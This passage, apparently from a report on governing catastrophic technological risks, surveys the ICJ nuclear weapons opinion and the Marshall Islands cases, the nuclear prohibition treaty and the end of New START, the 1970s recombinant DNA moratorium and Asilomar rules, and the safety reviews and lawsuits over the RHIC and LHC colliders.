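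That left the general law of war, which forbids weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers or that cause unnecessary suffering. The nuclear states accepted that this law applied to them. Britain argued that a small weapon fired at warships on the high seas might kill few civilians. The Court replied that no government had said when such limited use would be justified, or shown that it would not escalate into all-out nuclear war. It found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of war, but said it lacked the evidence to conclude that every use would break it.

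The Court also considered each state's right to survive, and hence to defend itself. Its central answer was that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be illegal, but that the Court could not say whether it would be legal or illegal "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake.

The judges split 7 to 7 on this paragraph, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote carried it. Three of those who voted no, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, thought the answer too permissive. They had also voted against the finding that no general prohibition existed. Ten of the 14 judges therefore considered the use of nuclear weapons at least generally illegal.

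The gap is large in practice, because national survival is the main reason nuclear states give for having these weapons. The Court also did not decide whether a state may risk human extinction to save itself. It wrote that nuclear weapons could destroy "all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet", but declined to estimate the risk of escalation.

The nuclear states kept their weapons and their policies. When the British government proposed to replace its nuclear submarines in 2006, it cited the court's opinion as rejecting the argument that using nuclear weapons would necessarily be unlawful. But the judges had also held unanimously that states must pursue disarmament talks and bring them to a conclusion, and the Marshall Islands later tried to enforce that duty.

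### Why the Marshall Islands lost

The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear states, accusing them of failing to negotiate disarmament. It wanted the Court to declare that they had broken the law and order them to comply within a year, according to ILA Reporter's *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (2017). Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* explains that only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and the other six did not consent to be sued.

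The three remaining cases failed in October 2016 on the preliminary point that the Court can settle only an existing dispute. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016), a dispute with Britain existed only if Britain was aware, or could not have been unaware, before the filing that the Marshall Islands opposed its position. The Marshall Islands relied partly on two speeches. In 2013 its foreign minister had urged all nuclear states to "intensify efforts" towards disarmament, which the Court considered an appeal, not an accusation. In February 2014, at a conference in Mexico, its representative accused the nuclear states of failing to meet their legal obligations. But the speech did not single out Britain's conduct, and Britain did not attend the conference.

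Britain knew of the accusation by the time of the hearings, where its lawyers contested it, but the Court held that the dispute had to exist before the lawsuit began. The judges in the British case divided 8 to 8, and President Ronny Abraham's casting vote again decided the matter. He said he had had reservations about the test when the Court adopted it but felt bound by precedent. Vice-President Abdulqawi Yusuf, dissenting, argued that the earlier cases did not support any requirement of awareness. Alvarez-Jimenez wrote that the Court had "bowed to nuclear weapons States".

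A letter to London accusing Britain by name would probably have fixed the defect. But in February 2017, Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the Court's jurisdiction, excluding cases about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear states in the NPT also take part.

The Marshall Islands also sued the United States in US federal court. The trial judge found that the Marshall Islands lacked standing, partly because an order to one country could not produce negotiations among several. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2017, reasoning that disarmament talks are a matter for the president and Congress.

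### The prohibition treaty and stigma

Governments without nuclear weapons then wrote a general ban, which the judges had not found in existing law. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in July 2017 and in force since January 2021, forbids its members to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, members also may not help anyone do what the treaty bans or let another state station nuclear weapons on their territory, and they must assist victims of past use and testing.

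Seventy-five countries have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and another 26 have signed but not ratified it. All nine nuclear states boycotted its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. None of the nuclear states has joined, and a treaty binds only its members, so it does not make any existing warhead illegal for its owner.

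Supporters hope the treaty will work indirectly, through stigma. If enough of the world treats nuclear weapons as illegitimate, voters in allied countries may object to hosting them, and banks and pension funds may stop investing in the companies that make them. The treaty does not mention investment, but campaigners argue that financing a manufacturer counts as assistance, which the treaty forbids. As a precedent, they can cite the 2008 treaty against cluster bombs. The United States never joined it, yet the last American manufacturer stopped making the bombs in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate.

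There is some evidence of a similar effect on nuclear weapons. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its shares in companies that make them, although the Dutch government had voted against the treaty six months before. But Norway's state fund began excluding such companies in 2006, before the treaty existed, so some investors would probably have sold without it. The companies can also withstand the loss of a few shareholders, because their customers are governments that regard the weapons as essential to national security.

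Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, told reporters at the review conference that the treaty had influenced the nuclear powers. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of its test veterans, and France had expanded compensation for victims of its tests. Both steps matter to the people concerned, but they address past harm and do not affect current arsenals.

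Those arsenals are growing. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a yearly survey, counted 9,745 warheads available for use in 2025, 141 more than the year before, according to NTN24's *Informe Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor advierte aumento de armas nucleares*. The survey also found 47 countries actively opposed to the treaty. So far the treaty has had no visible effect on how many weapons the nuclear states keep, but stigma may take decades to work, and nobody can know how large the arsenals would be without it.

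### The end of New START

The number of warheads fell sharply from 70,000 after the Cold War eased, helped by agreements between Washington and Moscow. The last of these, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

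President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump turned the offer down, and his administration wanted a new agreement that included China (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). China, whose arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, refused to take part (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits the two largest arsenals.

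The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but set no limits and announced no steps towards any. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it negotiates. The question of who should disarm first, which had divided Baruch and Gromyko, still came up that morning, when Trump told Fox News that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, and that this was "a hard thing for me to do".

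## Recombinant DNA research, 1973 to 1985

The biologists who first joined DNA from different species worked mainly in universities on public grants, so they were more exposed to outside pressure than the governments that built nuclear weapons, which could ignore most of it. In 1974, before any harm had occurred, their leaders asked the whole field to stop some experiments. They mostly feared that an altered microbe would escape and start an epidemic or spread cancer, and few spoke of extinction. The case matters here because later proposals copy it. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, describes calls in nanotechnology, geoengineering and AI for an "Asilomar Moment", named after the biologists' 1975 conference. An anniversary meeting in 2025 discussed mirror bacteria.

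### From one experiment to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to genes from bacteria. His student Janet Mertz was interested in growing the combined DNA in *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium common in the human gut. Mertz described the plan at a summer workshop, and one of the scientists there, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes Pollack calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the part that involved *E. coli*.

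Joining DNA soon became much easier. In 1972 Mertz found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, so any two pieces cut with it will join. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used the enzyme to combine two plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA, that carried resistance to different antibiotics, and put the result into *E. coli*. After Boyer described this work at a conference in June 1973, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

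Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, replied in the journal *Science* in July 1974. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

1. Making plasmids that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where those bacteria did not already have it.
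2. Joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

*E. coli* exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so a dangerous gene might spread unpredictably from a laboratory worker's gut. Berg's group admitted that this was a "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write rules, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

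No law backed the moratorium, but it was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Sundaram more cautiously says that scientists kept to it as far as anyone can know. They probably did so partly because the field was small, its members knew one another's work, and many of them depended on the same funders. It probably also helped that Boyer and Cohen were giving up their own experiments, and that everyone knew a meeting to reconsider the moratorium was only months away.

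### Asilomar, February 1975

Berg chose the final list of about 150 participants for the meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Nearly all were molecular biologists, about 60 of them from 12 countries outside the United States. A few lawyers came, and 16 journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended.

The organisers of the Asilomar conference left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, complained that they had defined the issue as a technical problem in need of "a technical fix". Leaving out warfare was a serious gap, because the Soviet Union, which sent delegates, was starting a secret programme to engineer diseases as weapons, and a voluntary agreement on laboratory safety could not stop it. The West learned how large the programme was only after a scientist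 defected in 1989.

On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The group wrote that decisions "must not be made without public participation" and asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had more say. Participants did not formally discuss the letter. That evening a law professor explained how injured people might sue the scientists, and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their research. Fredrickson, who became NIH director later that year, thought the lawyers' warnings made the scientists more determined to show that they could settle the matter themselves.

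The organisers spent the night writing a statement, and Berg put it to a vote shortly before lunch on the last day. Four or five people opposed it. Cohen objected that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording, and Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without such detailed restrictions. The new NIH committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

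### Matching containment to risk

The conference replaced the moratorium with containment requirements that were stricter for experiments with a higher estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
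| Low | Joining DNA from most cold-blooded animals to bacterial DNA | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that draws air inwards, microbes that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Adding antibiotic resistance to the most virulent human pathogens | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened microbes |

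Physical barriers work only if people use them properly. The conference therefore also recommended biological barriers, meaning bacteria and carriers of DNA that cannot survive or spread outside a laboratory, even if someone spills or swallows them. Berg and colleagues thought biological barriers could make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude", but wanted researchers to test whether the bacteria and carriers could survive or spread before relying on them.

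Some work remained off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products.

The scale depended on risks that nobody could measure. DNA from mammals went into a stricter class largely because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Fredrickson points out that the experiments that might have settled such questions were themselves restricted. The conference therefore started with strict levels and promised to revise them, up or down, as evidence came in.

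### The NIH guidelines

NIH issued its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and graded biological containment separately. The guidelines governed only research that NIH supported, and a scientist who broke them risked losing grants. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost grants after he tried in 1980 to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorisation. The US government later applied the same kind of funding condition to research on engineered influenza viruses.

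Funding rules gave NIH little control over private companies. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that other federal agencies compelled the few private laboratories to follow the guidelines. But the bioethicist LeRoy Walters, in a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, describes companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitting their proposals voluntarily, which suggests weaker control. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency that paid for most of the research should not also regulate it.

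Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a law because NIH could revise them quickly, but the first version had no clear procedure for revision. NIH did not ease the rules substantially until the end of 1978, in revised guidelines that took effect in January 1979. By then, experiments with *E. coli* had caused no known harm, and specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 had concluded that K-12, the laboratory strain researchers used, was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic pathogen. NIH relaxed the guidelines much further in the early 1980s. Walters estimates that the whole episode set research back by two or three years at most.

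### The citizens of Cambridge

On the day NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory. Nobel laureates were divided over the plan. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, told its scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, as shown in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976). He worried that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein", according to the local newspaper Cambridge Day (2026).

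On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work that required P3 or P4 laboratories, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council later extended the moratorium by four months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

The council also wanted a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose its members. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), he rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral members, because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because the dispute was among scientists and he thought it would be hard to find any who knew the subject and had not made up their minds. He instead appointed local residents, none of whom had done biological research. They included a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor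 and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases.

The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. It unanimously recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines, with some extra safeguards. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban failed, and that he then joined the rest of the council in voting for the ordinance.

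The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, regardless of who funded the work. Laboratories had to test their altered organisms for antibiotic resistance and try to detect any that had escaped into workers' bodies. They had to use a specially weakened microbe in all P3 experiments, and the city prohibited any experiments that NIH considered more hazardous than these. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, which was trivial for Harvard, and the more serious penalty of possible closure.

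Eight other cities and two states passed their own laws. The Cambridge ordinance did not drive the industry away, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city. Sam Lipson, a city health official, told Cambridge Day that companies valued the clear rules. The companies presumably also valued being close to Harvard and MIT.

### How the bills in Congress failed

Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research between 1976 and 1979. Fredrickson's staff drafted the first and mildest, which would have temporarily replaced local rules with federal ones. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a Reason article that opposed the idea. The commission would have resembled the bodies that regulated atomic energy.

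Biologists who had raised the alarm now worked to stop such laws. Norton Zinder, who had signed the 1974 letter, lobbied against a restrictive bill that the New York legislature had passed, and the governor vetoed it in 1977 as a threat to academic freedom, as Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) recounts. Scientists also argued that they had exaggerated the danger. K-12 could not settle in a healthy gut, they said, and nature seemed to produce similar combinations of DNA unaided. These findings were real, and they also suited the scientists' interest in avoiding regulation.

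Biologists and their universities did not all want the same legislation. Harvard, after its experience with the city council, pressed for a federal law that would override local ones, while other people fought to keep local powers. Kennedy postponed action on his bill in September 1977, and the legislation later failed in a House committee, partly because two of the chairmen involved disliked each other. Lobbying, aided by divisions in Congress, helped defeat the bills.

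### The National Environmental Policy Act and two lawsuits

Opponents had no law specific to recombinant DNA research, so they sued under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in January 1970. NEPA requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as approving an experiment, before taking them. Under the regulations of the early 1980s, an agency that was unsure whether the effects would be significant wrote a short environmental assessment. If it found that they would be, it had to prepare a full environmental impact statement covering the likely effects, the unavoidable harm and the alternatives; otherwise, it had to justify its finding that they would not.

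NEPA does not prohibit an agency from doing something dangerous. A court checks only whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences, and may not substitute its own choice for the agency's. NIH was still vulnerable to a legal challenge because it had issued its guidelines in 1976 before completing an impact statement.

In May 1977 lawyers for a child in Frederick, Maryland, asked a federal court to stop an experiment at nearby Fort Detrick, a former centre of germ-warfare research. To help find out how dangerous recombinant DNA was, NIH planned to put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes cancer in mice, into bacteria and test the result. The two sides agreed to suspend the case until NIH finished its impact statement, which it did that November.

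The judge refused an injunction in February 1978, in a decision reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter's *Mack v. Califano* (1978). He found that the impact statement met the "hard look" standard. The work would take place in a P4 laboratory, with a form of *E. coli* K-12 that needed chemicals not found in nature. He also found that none of the sworn statements from the plaintiff's witnesses established that harm was likely, and that an injunction would delay important scientific information. He did not discuss standing, which later became a major obstacle in such cases.

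The second case concerned bacteria that scientists planned to release into the environment. The 1976 guidelines had prohibited such releases, but NIH later changed its rules and approved a University of California plan to spray potato plants with bacteria modified to reduce frost damage. Three environmental groups and two individuals sued in September 1983. The trial judge blocked the experiment and barred NIH from approving any other releases.

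In February 1985, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the injunction against the California experiment in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*. The court held that NIH had not shown "the rigorous attention to environmental concerns demanded by law" and, in particular, had barely considered whether the bacteria might spread beyond the test site. The judges quoted a congressional report that called such releases a "low probability, high consequence risk". However, they lifted the wider ban as too broad, and the remaining injunction would last only until NIH produced an adequate assessment.

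The plaintiffs in the California case did not have to prove that the bacteria would hurt anyone, because NIH had skipped a step that the law required. At Fort Detrick the agency had done the paperwork, so the plaintiff needed evidence of likely harm and had none. NEPA is most useful to opponents when the danger is uncertain and the agency has been careless, but even then it usually delays the work rather than stopping it. In March 1986 a court upheld an Environmental Protection Agency permit for a test of altered bacteria, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). The first outdoor trials took place in California in 1987. NEPA also applies to private companies only when a federal agency is involved. A trial court ruled that NIH could review companies' release plans but did not have to, the trade publication Pink Sheet reported.

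### Whether Asilomar succeeded

Asilomar's defenders can point out that scientists stopped when asked, agreed on rules within a year and loosened them as they learned more. The National Library of Medicine adds that three decades of research did not accidentally create a new epidemic pathogen. This safety record is weak evidence for the rules, since the most feared experiments turned out to be much safer than people had thought. Walters makes a better case for the conference by arguing that caution was sensible given what anyone knew in 1975 and required fairly little sacrifice.

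Critics were also largely right that Asilomar kept the public out. The people who would gain from the research chose the participants, set the agenda and wrote the rules. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* argued that scientists with careers to advance might see the risks differently from most working people. The closed meeting did not calm the public either. Newspapers that had paid little attention to the subject ran scare stories afterwards, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, recalled that people took the scientists' restraint as a sign that the danger was real.

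Vellucci's proposed ban shows that outsiders could have shut the field down, as the organisers might have feared. But the Cambridge board studied the question for four months, reached nearly the same conclusion as NIH, and added precautions that laboratories could accept. In 1978 the secretary of health, Joseph Califano, had lay members added to the NIH committee. Fredrickson worried that they would not follow the science but accepted them, and he later decided that they had helped to calm the dispute.

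## Particle colliders and the lawsuits to stop them

Particle colliders smash two beams of particles together at nearly the speed of light so that physicists can study the debris. Two colliders caused most of the alarm. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, New York, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), in a 27-kilometre tunnel under the Swiss-French border, collides protons, and sometimes lead nuclei, at much higher energies. As with the first atomic bomb, people feared that the experiment itself could cause a catastrophe, and physicists with a stake in it did most of the safety calculations. This time, the public knew about the concern beforehand, and opponents could go to court.

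### Strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who worried that RHIC might create a black hole. According to Johnson's (2009) law review article *The Black Hole Case*, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied in the magazine that a black hole was not a credible danger. Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize, added that the collider might conceivably produce "strangelets", though he did not think they would cause a disaster either. Questions about RHIC's safety then spread through the news media.

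Protons and neutrons consist mainly of smaller particles called up quarks and down quarks. Strange matter would also contain strange quarks, and some theorists think it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A strangelet is a tiny lump of strange matter. If it had a negative charge, it would attract atomic nuclei, turn them into more strange matter and keep growing until the Earth was a dense ball about a hundred metres across.

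Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, listed four conditions for this disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to do damage, a collision would have to be able to make one, and the stable form would have to be negatively charged, because a positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and do no harm. They thought each condition unlikely.

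A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that not even light can escape. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, no collider could make one, because two LHC protons collide with only about the energy of two colliding mosquitoes. In 2001, however, theorists calculated that if space has extra, hidden dimensions, gravity might be much stronger at very short distances, and the LHC might make a black hole every second. Stephen Hawking's 1974 theory predicts that such a small black hole would evaporate almost at once, but nobody has observed a black hole evaporating. One that survived might settle inside the Earth and slowly swallow it.

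Vacuum decay would destroy far more than the Earth. Physicists think empty space has a structure and might exist in several states, much as water can be liquid or ice. If its present state is not the most stable one, a violent enough collision might create a bubble of a more stable state. The bubble would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

### The cosmic-ray argument and its repair

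The physicists' main reply was that nature had already done the experiment. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit the Earth with far more energy than any collider can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated that 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays have struck the Earth with at least the energy of an LHC collision. CERN expected about 10^17 proton collisions in each of its two main detectors over the whole project, so the ratio is

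3 × 10^22 ÷ (2 × 10^17) = 150,000.

Cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of more than a hundred thousand LHC programmes on Earth, and the planet has survived. The argument is stronger for vacuum decay, because a bubble that formed far away would also have reached us. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees counted about 10^47 comparable collisions in the part of the universe's history that could have affected the Earth. RHIC would make about 2 × 10^11, so Jaffe and colleagues put the chance that it would trigger vacuum decay below 2 in 10^36.

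But a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything the collision creates keeps moving at great speed. In a collider, the beams meet head-on and their momentum largely cancels, so the product may move slowly enough to stay in the Earth. The Earth would stop an electrically charged black hole even if it began at high speed, but a fast neutral one could pass through. The Earth's survival therefore does not prove that a slow neutral black hole would be harmless.

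Physicists had dealt with this gap for strangelets in 1999. Cosmic rays sometimes collide with each other in space and leave their products nearly at rest. Some would drift into the clouds of gas that form stars, and a dangerous strangelet would convert the star that formed around it in an explosion like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, which limits how often this can happen.

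In 2008, shortly before the LHC was due to start, the safety argument for black holes was repaired by Steven Giddings, one of the theorists who had predicted that the LHC might make them, and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), they assumed that the holes would appear, fail to evaporate and carry no charge, and calculated how quickly one would grow. It would be much smaller than an atom, and atoms are mostly empty space, so it would seldom meet anything to absorb. Its growth rate depends on the number of dimensions, counting time as one. With seven or more, the Earth would survive for billions of years. With five, Johnson reports, it might survive for as little as 300,000 years, which Giddings and Mangano did not find reassuring enough.

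Giddings and Mangano therefore looked for objects dense enough to trap even a fast neutral black hole, and considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars. If cosmic rays could make dangerous black holes, some would have got stuck inside these stars and consumed them long ago. Neutron stars proved less useful than they had hoped, because their magnetic fields slow down incoming cosmic rays. But they found eight white dwarfs with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. The survival of those eight stars is the evidence that the LHC cannot make a black hole that would consume the Earth within a few hundred thousand years.

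### Who wrote the safety reviews

Brookhaven's director commissioned the 1999 review from four physicists: Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself. They found that well-established physics "firmly excluded" all three disasters. The supernova argument came from three theorists at CERN, Arnon Dar, Álvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, they concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt", but admitted that someone could always invent a hypothesis to escape the evidence. For example, strangelets might stop growing once they reached the mass of the Earth, and a lump of that size inside a star would be hard to notice.

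CERN published its first review of the LHC in 2003. It called the six reviewers independent, although one of them worked at CERN. They accepted that extra dimensions might allow black holes to form, but said the holes would evaporate. In 2004 William Unruh, whose earlier work had helped establish the theory of evaporation, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that evaporation "remains an open question". Unruh later complained that the LHC's critics had missed his point, and said physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

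Ellis, Giudice, Mangano, Igor Tkachev and Urs Wiedemann then wrote the 2008 review for CERN. The first version listed all five as members of CERN's theory division, and a revised version listed Tkachev at an institute in Moscow. The review relied heavily on the work about dense stars, which Mangano had co-written. Johnson points out that the assurances grew stronger as they moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano had found no risk "of any significance", the five reviewers found "no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee excluded "any possibility" of danger, though the evidence had not changed.

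### Kent's arithmetic

Adrian Kent's figure of 120 expected deaths came from the supernova argument, which put the chance of a rapid disaster below 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years. Dar, de Rújula and Heinz had said this meant RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But 500 million years is 50 million ten-year runs, and

50,000,000 × 0.00000002 = 1.

No probability can exceed 1, so an upper limit of 1 rules out nothing. Kent observed that the result was consistent with a high probability that RHIC would destroy the Earth at some point in the 500 million years considered.

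The Brookhaven panel had made a similar mistake. It calculated several limits on the risk from the survival of the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Under the most cautious assumptions the limit was about 1 in 10,000, which the panel described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". With 6 billion people alive, a risk at that limit would mean 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent complained, the panel refined its calculation and lowered the limit tenfold, which still allows 60,000 expected deaths. It also removed the reassuring words and said it would not try to decide how much risk was acceptable.

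Kent understood that the US government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the original version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected text.

Jaffe and colleagues replied that these limits had never been central to their case. They trusted the theoretical arguments and pointed out that anyone willing to assume bad enough physics can get around any limit. Kent thought this position might be defensible, but it was not the one Brookhaven had originally publicised.

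### The chance that the argument is flawed

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) raised the more general problem that a safety review gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own reasoning is right. The same problem applies to the calculations made before the first atomic bomb test.

Let X mean that the disaster happens, and A that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the total probability of disaster is the sum of two parts:

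P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

Write P(X|A) for the probability of X if A is true. The probability that both are true is then P(X|A) multiplied by P(A). The same rule applies when the argument is unsound, so

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose a review puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is. Then

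P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the review's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so it would have barely changed if the reviewers had calculated a probability of zero. With 6.5 billion people alive, expected deaths rise from 6.5 to about 6,500.

A reasonable guess for the chance that a safety argument contains a serious flaw is one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. They also count about 30 steps in the supernova argument. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%.

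In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument that it was safe. Nobody could observe a universe in which the Earth had already been destroyed, so our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected the argument using estimates of when planets formed, and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

The total therefore depends on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. If that chance is one in a million rather than one in a thousand, the total in the example above is about two in a billion, or 13 expected deaths. The physicists had reasons to choose a very low number. Jaffe and colleagues wrote that the assumptions needed to invalidate the cosmic-ray evidence would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. Ellis and colleagues knew of no consistent theory in which a microscopic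 black hole would be stable, neutral and able to absorb matter.

Ord and colleagues wanted an explicit argument that disaster would be unlikely even if the safety case were flawed. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, in a world of 6.5 billion people, then the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a figure without a substantial argument. Disaster would require many unlikely things to all be true, which suggests that the real figure is much lower than 0.15%, but the reviewers never estimated it.

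An undetected flaw in one safety argument can be less dangerous when other arguments support the same conclusion. Giddings and Mangano argued that black holes should evaporate, that stable ones should keep an electric charge, and that the survival of dense stars rules out dangerous black holes that do neither. If each argument had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, all three would fail in only one case in a million. But the arguments share some physics, so they are not fully independent.

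### The lawsuits

Wagner sued in US courts in 1999 and 2000 to stop RHIC. Neither suit led to an order against the laboratory, which began collisions in June 2000. A court dismissed the litigation in 2001.

The LHC was harder to challenge in court because CERN is an international organisation, and its treaties with Switzerland and France give it immunity from their courts. A suit in Switzerland failed for that reason in 2008. Other opponents sued governments that supported CERN.

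In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho, acting without a lawyer, sued the US Department of Energy and others in federal court in Hawaii. Their case, *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which applies only to major federal actions. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the LHC's cost. In September Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction because the American role in the project was too small to make it a major federal action. She wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that it belonged in politics.

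Wagner appealed, and in August 2010 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal because he lacked standing. The judges held that a speculative fear of future harm was not an injury. They added that the United States was only an observer at CERN and did not control it, so the government's failure to prepare an environmental impact statement would not be the cause if the Earth were destroyed.

In August 2008 opponents asked the European Court of Human Rights to halt the LHC while it considered a complaint against Austria. The court refused in a brief e-mail that gave no reasons.

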